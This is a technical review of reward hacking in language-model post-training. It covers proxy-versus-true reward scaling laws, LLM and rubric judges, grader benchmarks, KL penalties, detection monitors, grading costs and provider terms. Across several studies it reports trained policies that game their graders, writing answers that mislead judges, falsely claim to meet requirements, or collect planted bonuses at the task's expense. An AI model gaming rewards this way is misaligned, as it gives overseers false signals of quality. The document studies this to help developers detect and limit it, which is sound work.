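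Reward hacking means raising a grader's score without improving what the score was meant to measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines a closely related term, overoptimisation, as the stage at which raising the proxy reward (the score that training tries to increase) lowers the true reward.

### How hard each use pushes on the score

Reading a score once puts no pressure on it, because the model stays as it was.

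Developers add a little more pressure when they choose the checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) with the highest score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and chance shifts each one's mean score independently by about 0.7 points. On average, the highest-scoring checkpoint will look about 1.1 points better than it is. Grading it again on new prompts removes this error, but not a consistent bias such as scoring long answers too high.

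Best-of-n selection makes a separate choice for every prompt. The usual estimate of its effect is the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. Rank all the answers the model might write by score, and let $u$ be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ answers can be the winner and the other $n-1$ must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

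$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 4$ this gives 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64, and for $n = 1{,}024$ it gives 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93. Writing 256 times as many answers increases the shift about ninefold. The estimate assumes that no two answers tie, and ties make the real shift smaller. It does not apply to choosing a checkpoint, because checkpoints are different models, not independent answers from one model. The chosen checkpoint's distance from the starting model depends on the training between them, not on how many checkpoints were available.

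Reinforcement learning optimizes hardest against the grader. Best-of-n can pick only from answers the model already writes, and a shift of 20 would take more than a billion answers per prompt. A policy in training can move that far in small steps, because each update makes high-scoring answers more common and the next batch is sampled from the updated policy. In the example above, the policy would write the overrated answer more and more often, and after enough steps might write little else.

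A policy has to come across a grader's error before it can exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems against seven LLM judges in 36 runs. For each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the starting policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest product. The kind the judge accepted most often was the first exploited in only six of those runs.

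A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared one judge with the model its developers had fine-tuned to make it. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge made more of the mistakes that the policy could find, even though it made fewer mistakes overall.

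Exploitation was more common in these runs than it would otherwise have been, because Lyu and colleagues had first fine-tuned the policies to write such answers occasionally. In the control runs without that step, no policy exploited the judge within 300 training steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its GRPO group to earn a reward and so gets a large advantage.

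### How true quality rises and falls

To observe overoptimisation, researchers need to measure the true quality of a policy's answers at many points in training, and people cannot grade that many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human graders with a "gold-standard" reward model. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then used the proxies for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. The gold-standard model's scores for the resulting answers counted as their true quality by definition, so the researchers could measure true quality as easily as the proxy score.

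They fitted a separate curve for each method. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the proxy's errors offset that rise. Both constants differ between methods.

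Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the peak is at a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 answers per prompt. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. A policy can therefore be well past its peak and still be better than the model it started from. The proxy's score is still rising at that point, so a developer who sees only that score can't detect the decline.

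Early gains also require less divergence than later gains of the same size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes the gain in the first part of the curve as growing with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the divergence adds at most about 41% to the gain.

Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to make them worse, but the relation between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's number of parameters. This let them predict the gold score that optimising against a proxy of a given size would reach.

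Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which train directly on preference pairs, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 as a stand-in for true quality. The curve used to describe overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length during training did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

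All these curves depend on the gold-standard model that stands in for human judgment. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the proxy no longer predicts the gold-standard model's scores. If both scores keep rising, either the answers are getting better or the policy has learned to exploit errors that both graders make.

### Judges that agree equally well

Liu and colleagues used the same design with LLM judges. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It graded about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its grades.

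Non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to state the grade directly. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its grades. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81},$$

where $s$ is the reference grade and $\hat{s}$ the judge's own. Being one point off costs very little, and being nine points off costs everything. In practice this second stage mostly cured badly formatted output.

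On a fixed test set of 738 examples, the fine-tuned judges agreed with the reference judge to a similar degree. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. The non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters (14B) scored 87.8. The reasoning judges scored 85.9 at 4B and 89.3 at 8B. Anyone choosing by agreement alone would have had little reason to prefer the 4B reasoning judge to the 14B non-reasoning judge.

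The researchers then trained three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the reference judge graded each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts. With non-reasoning judges of every size, most policies eventually got the highest possible grade from the judge they were trained against, while their grades from the reference judge rose and then collapsed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found the same pattern with reward models.

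Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges again earned nearly full marks from their training judge, but this time the reference judge's grades rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. This was a success by the experiment's own standard.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the high-scoring policies had learned to mislead judges, including judges that had played no part in training. The Llama policies did very well on a newer version of Arena-Hard, on which GPT-4.1 did the judging:

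| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with an 8B pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the 4B pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |

These scores include the benchmark's correction for style. Without that correction, the policy trained with the pairwise judge won 99.2% of the creative writing comparisons, ten points more than o3. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

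The result weakens the usual defence against reward hacking, which is to check the policy with a stronger judge. The reference judge was much larger than the training judges. GPT-4.1 came from outside the experiment, was given different prompts, and compared answers in pairs instead of grading them singly. A drop in a stronger judge's score is still good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rise is weaker evidence that the answers have improved unless someone has also read them.

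### What grader benchmarks predict

Developers usually can't try every candidate grader in a full training run, so they use benchmarks to help them choose. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces one and tests how well it predicts results in use. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on six subjects, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%.

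RewardBench 2 scores were a good predictor of how well reward models did at best-of-n selection. The researchers had one model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answers. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they selected.

The link between benchmark score and policy quality was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model with PPO against 17 reward models. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, comparable to one trained with DPO on similar data.

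Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These reward models were built from a different base model than the policy's. Training a reward model on prompts unlike those in the PPO run also hurt performance. A general benchmark can't detect either mismatch, since both depend on the policy as much as on the grader. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one. They call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training.

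Best-of-n is easier to predict because, as in the benchmark, the grader ranks a few answers that an unchanged model has written. In reinforcement learning, the answers change as the policy does, and reward variance matters too. The PPO comparison may make the reward models look better than they are, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each one's runs. A reward model that improved a policy and later ruined it would look as good as one that never ruined it.

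*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy separately with each of two open graders, which write out their reasons before choosing between two answers.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with the wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
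| Correct verdicts with the wrong reason, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct verdicts with the wrong reason, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |
| Policy's average benchmark score | Improved | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs. To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each grader's reasons with a reference explanation. In one illustration, someone upset about a failed presentation gets two replies, one kind and one clinical. A grader correctly prefers the kind reply, but gives that reply's bulleted list as the reason. A benchmark would count the verdict as correct, but a policy trained against this grader could learn to write lists.

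The team then counted a verdict as correct only if its reason was also right. This stricter score correlated with the quality of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The true difference is probably smaller, because these figures come from a handful of graders, some of which the team had trained specifically to give the right reasons. On HelpSteer3, the graders' accuracies also all fell between about 73% and 76%, and such small differences in accuracy can predict little about policy quality.

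Training the 14B grader for correct verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding the grader only when both verdict and reason were right lowered that share to 29.2%. The policy trained with this second grader averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the verdict-only grader and 53.9 before training.

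Almost all of that last gain came from tests of conversation and general helpfulness. The policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 26.5 to 60.2, while its results in maths, science and programming fell slightly. Given Liu and colleagues' findings, a large gain on Arena-Hard is not enough to show that the answers got much better.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experience from a full development project at Nvidia. The researchers trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, which scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 on the original RewardBench, and used them to train a 7B policy. Reward models with low benchmark scores usually led to poor policies, but the one with the highest score did not necessarily lead to the best policy. The researchers suspect that above about 90, a further point on the benchmark does little to predict how good the policy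 will be, and that a reward model's particular weaknesses matter more.

In their comparison, the largest reward model did give the best policy. The 7B reward model raised the policy's Arena-Hard score largely by making its answers longer, and much of the gain disappeared after a correction for style. With the 72B model, answer lengths stayed far more stable, and accuracy on a maths competition was about 3% higher than with the 7B model. In programming, the choice of reward model made a difference of less than 1%.

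The three studies are consistent if accuracy works as a threshold. A grader that often ranks answers wrongly trains a model poorly. Among graders that pass the threshold, the outcome depends on which mistakes remain, how easily the policy can find them, and how well the grader suits the policy. Accuracy on answers the policy didn't write measures none of these.

### Weak and strong graders with rubrics

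Grading against a rubric should leave less room for vague preferences, such as favouring longer answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, tested how far this helps. In it, researchers at Scale AI trained a Qwen2.5 7B policy on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and gpt-oss-120b as the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence the training.

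To track the hacking, the researchers identified every 25 steps the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to its training grader. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
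| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | Reached 0.316 at the last checkpoint |

A fixed test of a grader can be misleading. In medicine, the weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria before training. Among the credits the policy gained during training, the panel rejected a share four to six times as high, which means the policy's progress was concentrated where the grader was wrong.

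HealthBench's physician-written rubrics provided an outside check on the medical runs. When the policy was trained against the weak grader, its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward was still rising. When it was trained against the strong grader, its score improved until the end of training. The larger 14B and 32B policies exploited the weak grader at about the same rate as the 7B policy.

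The strong grader applied the rubrics well, but the rubrics were incomplete. Using the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the trained medical policy's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Nearly all the weight in the rubrics was on things an answer should contain, so a longer answer lost few points for errors.

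This also limits what the HealthBench check can show. About three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is likewise on things an answer should contain. The rising score confirms that the policy learned to meet physicians' criteria, not just to exploit one grader, but it can't show whether a doctor would prefer the answers as a whole. The panel can't show that either, since it consists of language models, and the researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind.

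Wang, Hao and colleagues (June 2026) reproduced this kind of reward hacking under controlled conditions in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They planted a known bias in the grader by having one judge grade each answer against a rubric and a second add a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature. They tried four such features: certain words, a warm tone, self-praise and a particular format. Because they recorded the two parts of the reward separately, they could see when a policy began to collect the bonus at the expense of the task.

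For each grader bias, the researchers trained a 4B policy on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medicine. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It appeared sooner when the favoured feature tended to occur early in training in answers that were good anyway, so that the policy learned the feature along with the task. In the two runs without hacking, the researchers think the feature was so rare that the policy would have needed longer to find it. A short trial run can therefore make a biased grader look safe.

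The damage showed up on tests close to the training task. Training for instruction-following without a planted bias raised the score on a strict benchmark from 31.7 to 33.3, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7. The Arena-Hard score of the policy trained with the bonus went from 10.3 to 10.5. An evaluator who checked that policy only with a general benchmark and an LLM judge would have missed the damage. In medicine, training without the bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with it lowered the score to 36.1.

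### Which remedies help

Larger graders help, but mainly by delaying the problem. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, policies trained against larger non-reasoning judges peaked higher and collapsed later, but every policy had collapsed by the end. The Nvidia team got better results with a 72B reward model, but their run lasted about 800 steps and used only prompts from the reward model's training data. They had found that unfamiliar prompts could destabilize or ruin training. The strong rubric grader cut the number of wrongly awarded credits to about a seventh, but the remaining errors were of the same kinds, such as giving credit for a criterion that the answer only partly met.

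Reasoning made the largest difference in Liu and colleagues' results, though it is hard to call it a cure. They tested several variants of their judges:

| Judge | Agreement with reference judge | Policies' grades from reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Failed to reach a high level |
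| 8B, short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning |
| 8B, long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Reasoning helped only when the judge had learned it by imitating the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Imitation may have made the small judge reproduce the reference judge's scoring more closely, including its errors, so that a policy trained against the small judge also scored well with the reference judge. If so, the reasoning judges were better at matching gpt-oss-120b's judgements but not necessarily at recognising good answers. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to guard against the policies' behaviour, without success.

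The reference judge wrote a set of the rubrics in the table for each prompt. The rubrics improved agreement, with a large gain from 41.7 to 60.9 for a 14B judge without fine-tuning, but they did not prevent reward hacking. Together with the Scale AI results, this suggests that how well a rubric works depends on the grader that applies it and the faults it penalises.

The evidence on KL penalties appears mixed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their 14B non-reasoning judge, and the policies hacked the reward at all four. However, Wang, Lee and colleagues needed a penalty and adjustments to the reward to keep training stable with their smaller reward models, though not with the 72B one.

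The arithmetic of the penalty explains much of this. For the objective with penalty strength $\lambda$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers are overrated and score 10, while the rest score 7. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the overrated answers grow to 80% of the output. With $\lambda$ at 1 they make up 17%, and with $\lambda$ at 3 only 3%. A strong penalty limits the damage and can stop a policy from going far past the point where its quality peaks, which matters most with an unreliable grader. But the formula contains only the score and the starting probability, so an excellent answer that deserved its 10 would stay just as rare.

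Stopping at the right moment has a similar effect, if developers can find the moment. The training reward is no help, since in the Scale AI runs with the weak grader it was highest at or near the end. The researchers proposed a measure that needs no second grader. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric in view:

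$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big],$$

averaged per token. The closer $\Delta$ is to zero, the more the policy writes by default what it would write if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score did. It tells developers when a policy has stopped learning what the rubric asks for, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

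Developers can also use another model to monitor training. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that searches the training logs for signs of reward hacking by comparing early answers with late ones. The agent had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. In the six runs with hacking, its best version estimated when the hacking began to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which checked one step at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six. Each of those runs had a single planted bias, but a real grader may have several.

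## Cost, updating and permitted use

Larger graders and longer reasoning both made reward hacking slower or rarer, but they also make each grade more expensive. The added expense grows with the number of grades, and a training run can need thousands of times as many as an evaluation.

### What human labels cost

AlpacaFarm reports what the same human annotators cost for labelling training data and for evaluation. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues tested 34 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time, paying them a median of $21 an hour. Labelling the 10,000 training pairs was a one-time cost of about $3,000. Comparing one model's answers with the baseline's on 805 prompts cost $242.

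Training labels and evaluations both cost about 30 cents per comparison. The team could train any number of policies on the same 10,000 labelled pairs, but each new model needed its own evaluation, so after 13 models the evaluations would have cost more than the training labels. With 805 prompts, the win rates had a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Halving that error would take four times as many prompts and raise the cost to about $970 per model.

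At $21 an hour, 30 cents pays for less than a minute of work. That may be enough for short answers to simple instructions, but in Feng and colleagues' timing test, people took 10.4 minutes to compare two similar answers. At the same wage, each comparison would cost $3.64, and 805 would cost about $2,900. Doctors and lawyers would charge much more.

Dubois and colleagues report that their simulated annotators cost $6 or $12 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $300 for human annotators. Even at the higher price, evaluating a model on 805 prompts costs less than $10, so a team can afford to test many versions during development.

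### How many grades a training run needs

Developers can buy a fixed set of preference pairs before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new answers, and the grader has to score all of them. Liu and colleagues trained their policies for up to 1,200 steps, with a batch size of 1,024 and eight answers per prompt. If the batch size counts answers, a full run needs about 1.2 million grades. If it counts prompts, the run needs

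$$1{,}200 \times 1{,}024 \times 8 \approx 9.8 \text{ million}.$$

Liu and colleagues do not specify whether their batch size counts prompts or answers, but they used verl, an open training library. According to the page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* in verl's manual, the batch size is the number of prompts, and the number of answers is the batch size times the samples per prompt. The larger figure is therefore more likely. Testing a policy at one point in training took 1,000 grades, so even 50 such tests would add about half a percent to the total.

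At AlpacaFarm's prices, 9.8 million human judgements would cost about $2.9 million, and the same number from its simulated annotators would cost up to $118,000. The prices are for pairwise comparisons in 2023, so these totals indicate only the rough scale.

Liu and colleagues ran their own judges instead of paying per grade. They used four machines with eight GPUs (the processors that run the models) each for the policy, and another four for the reasoning judge. A full run took about 120 hours, so grading alone used about 3,840 GPU-hours. Running the judge for one policy therefore took more GPU time than training a reasoning judge, which appears from their figures to have taken between 800 and 1,500 GPU-hours.

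A reasoning judge is expensive mainly because it generates a lot of text, whereas a standard reward model generates none. The 8B judge averages 982 tokens per grade, so it needs about a million tokens to grade 1,000 test answers and almost 10 billion to produce 9.8 million grades.

Because of these costs, Liu and colleagues kept their reasoning judges smaller than their other judges. Their pairwise judge compared each answer with the seven others to the same prompt, and the answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Training with this judge took about six times as long on the same hardware, so a 120-hour run would take a month. They therefore did not try it on a larger scale.

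If a careful judge costs 5 cents per grade, grading 1,000 test answers costs $50, which most teams can afford, but grading 9.8 million training answers costs $490,000. Developers therefore have good reason to train with a small reward model or a cheap judge and save a slower judge for evaluation.

A small grader can be more accurate than a large one. The best result that Malik and colleagues reported on RewardBench 2 in 2025 was 84.1, from a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 as an LLM judge, and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5. Gemini was much better than the reward model at maths, with 89.8 against 77.6, but worse at checking facts and at noticing answers that missed the point of the question. Newer LLM judges may have closed the gap. The bigger worry about cheap graders is that policies trained against them may learn to exploit them, as happened with every policy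 that Liu and colleagues trained against a judge without reasoning.

### Freezing and refreshing a grader

Evaluators keep a judge fixed so that scores stay comparable. The newer version of Arena-Hard offers GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as its default judges. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because OpenAI labelled its versions more clearly, which made the results easier to reproduce.

In training, developers need a grader that can judge the policy's current answers, which change as the policy learns. *DeepSeekMath* therefore retrained its reward model during training on the policy's new answers. This month's rewards don't have to be comparable with last month's, because GRPO compares answers only within a group.

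A frozen evaluation judge has a similar problem, because the models it grades keep improving. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy such a judge loses. They collected answers to difficult maths problems from nine models released between June 2024 and March 2025. The four weaker models, which were mostly older, solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single try, and the five stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. The judges were given pairs of answers written by the same model, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one.

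The researchers fine-tuned three open models as judges, using three training methods, on the weaker models' answers. All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by between 0.9 and 6.2 points. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers instead did better on those answers by between 0.3 and 7.6 points. The results for judges trained with DPO were:

| Judge | Change when grading stronger models | Gain there from training on stronger models' answers | Effect of that training on grading weaker models |
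|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Mistral 24B | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |

The losses in the first column could mean that the judges were out of date, but a stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. The second column is better evidence of whether a judge was out of date, since it compares two judges on the same answers. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO, the Llama judge lost 4.1 points on the stronger models' answers, but training on those answers recovered only 0.3. Old data was probably not that judge's main problem, unless the training method was poor at using the new data.

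Developers can sometimes update an existing judge instead of training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues also took the DPO judges that had learned from weaker models and trained them further on the stronger models' answers. When tested on those answers, the updated Ministral judge matched its counterpart trained on them from scratch, the Mistral judge came within 0.7 points of its counterpart, and the Llama judge was 3.3 points behind.

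Nearly all the judges were also less accurate, by up to 10.2 points, on questions they hadn't seen in training, even when the answers came from the same group of models. A team that replaces its test questions every year should therefore recheck its judge each time. In reinforcement learning, developers usually know the prompts in advance and can train the grader on the same ones.

Singh and colleagues conclude that an updated judge can replace an old one with little loss, because its accuracy on the weaker models' answers changed by only −3.3 to +2.1 points. But judges with similar accuracy can still give different scores. Two judges that each judge about 70% of pairs correctly can disagree on up to 60% of them if they never misjudge the same pair.

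### When a provider changes a hosted judge

A developer who has downloaded an open model can keep using the same judge for years, but a hosted judge, which runs on its provider's computers, can change or disappear. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement with business customers allows the company to update its services periodically. If an update materially reduces what a service can do, OpenAI has to notify the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The right to end the agreement this way does not apply to beta features. The clause does not give customers a right to keep using the earlier version.

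Once a provider retires a judge, nobody can add new models to a results table that depends on it. Evaluators who kept the old answers can regrade them all with another judge. They also need to compare the new judge with human labels, at least the existing ones, because the old judge's error rates don't apply to it. Evaluators who kept only the scores have to run the old models again to compare them with new ones, and the old models may have been retired too.

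Training labels remain usable after the judge that produced them becomes unavailable. A team can still train on preference pairs that GPT-4 labelled in 2023, but it can't label new pairs in exactly the same way. Losing the judge also makes its labels harder to study, as *How Language Models Learn Taste* reports for GPT-4o.

Changing the judge during reinforcement learning directly affects the policy. In GRPO, a uniformly stricter version does no harm if the same version grades the whole group. But if the new version favours long answers more than the old one did, the policy will start to write them, and the developer may not know why.

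### What providers' terms allow

Some providers restrict how their models can be used to train competing ones, which can affect whether a developer may use a hosted judge's grades as training labels. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, customers own the output they receive but may not use it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services.

There are two exceptions. Customers may use output to develop models primarily intended to categorise, classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute those models or make them commercially available to others. They may also use it to fine-tune models that OpenAI provides for that purpose.

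The agreement has no clause on using output to evaluate other models and does not mention reward models. It does not define "develop" or specify whether the word covers using a judge's scores to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI has since issued a newer edition of the agreement, so customers should check the wording that applies to them. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, take precedence where they conflict with the agreement, but contain nothing about training competing models or evaluating models.

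Anthropic's commercial terms restrict both what customers may use its services for and what they may do with the output. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that bars customers from using the services to create a rival offering, "including to train competing AI models", without Anthropic's express approval. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* gives 17 June 2025 as their effective date and notes that customers own their outputs. An earlier copy published by Anthropic has almost the same restriction.

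The terms for individual users are worded more broadly. Individual users may not use Anthropic's services to build anything that competes with them, and the terms give developing or training any AI model or algorithm as an example. Neither this restriction nor the one in the commercial terms mentions using Claude to evaluate another model.

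## Graders used for both evaluation and training

Developers often use the same judging model, criteria or prompt for both evaluation and training, although cost, upkeep and providers' terms all give them reasons to use different graders.

### Judges as a direct source of rewards

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls RLAIF "distilled" when a reward model learns from a judge's labels. In direct RLAIF, Lee and colleagues left out the reward model and had the judge score the policy's new answers at each training step. The reward is the judge's expected score on a scale from 1 to 10, rescaled to between −1 and 1. With linear rescaling, an expected score of 7.4 becomes 0.42.

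The judge in these experiments was a small version of PaLM 2, the same size as the policy. For summaries, 60% of the time human evaluators preferred the policy trained this way to one trained with a reward model that had learned from an equally small judge. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model as the policy before training. Evaluators still preferred the trained policy's replies to the original's 66% of the time, so the model could apparently identify better replies than it usually wrote.

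Lee and colleagues kept the judge fixed during training, but in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues let it change along with the policy. Their model writes several answers to a prompt, then grades them according to judging instructions. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a preference pair, DPO trains the model on such pairs, and the updated model repeats the process. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) groups this with other methods that use the same model as student and teacher. If the model's grades for its own answers rise from one round to the next, an outside grader is needed to determine whether the answers may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient.

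In *AdvancedIF*, a more recent report from Meta, He, Li and colleagues (2025) name the grader that produced their rewards. They trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using a second copy of the same model as the judge. They first had people check answers against rubrics and explain each verdict. They then trained the judge to imitate these checks on about 5,000 prompts, followed by reinforcement learning on about 14,000, with a reward equal to the share of criteria on which it agreed with the human.

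The researchers measured the judge's agreement with people by F1 score, where 1 means no mistakes. The score rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after imitation training and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning, about the same as the 0.723 of OpenAI's o3-mini. The untrained judge was also easier to fool, for example with answers that included a claim to have met all the requirements. Meta used its own judge for training and o3-mini for the published test scores.

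### Reward models that write reasons

A generative reward model writes out its assessment before giving a score, as an LLM judge often does. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called DeepSeek-GRM. Given a question and one or more answers, it writes principles suited to that question, critiques each answer against them, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. For the bicarbonate question, the principles might include the safety of the first dose and a clear explanation of why that dose is only partial.

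DeepSeek-GRM learned to grade in two stages. In the first, a pretrained model graded answers whose quality the researchers already knew. They discarded assessments that led to the wrong result, along with questions the model always got right, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining assessments. In the second stage, they trained the grader with reinforcement learning, using it as the policy. It received a reward of 1 if it scored the best answer above all the others, and −1 otherwise.

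Suppose the second of three answers is the best. Scores of 6, 8 and 7 earn the grader a reward of 1, while 6, 8 and 8 earn −1, so it learns to avoid ties for first place. Scores of 1, 10 and 2 also earn 1, because with several answers the reward depends only on whether the best answer alone gets the top score. The training data also included single answers, for which the grader had to match the recorded score exactly. These examples tie the scores to a fixed scale, which evaluation needs.

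A standard reward model always gives the same score to the same answer. DeepSeek-GRM can write different principles each time, so the researchers ran it repeatedly and added up the scores. With 32 runs, the total can be any whole number from 32 to 320, which produces far fewer ties than a ten-point scale. Its average result on reward-model benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one run to 71.0 with 32, and to 72.8 when a second reward model discarded the less reliable half of the assessments. A developer could use many runs per answer to evaluate a thousand answers, but only one per answer in training, where 32 would multiply an already large amount of computation.

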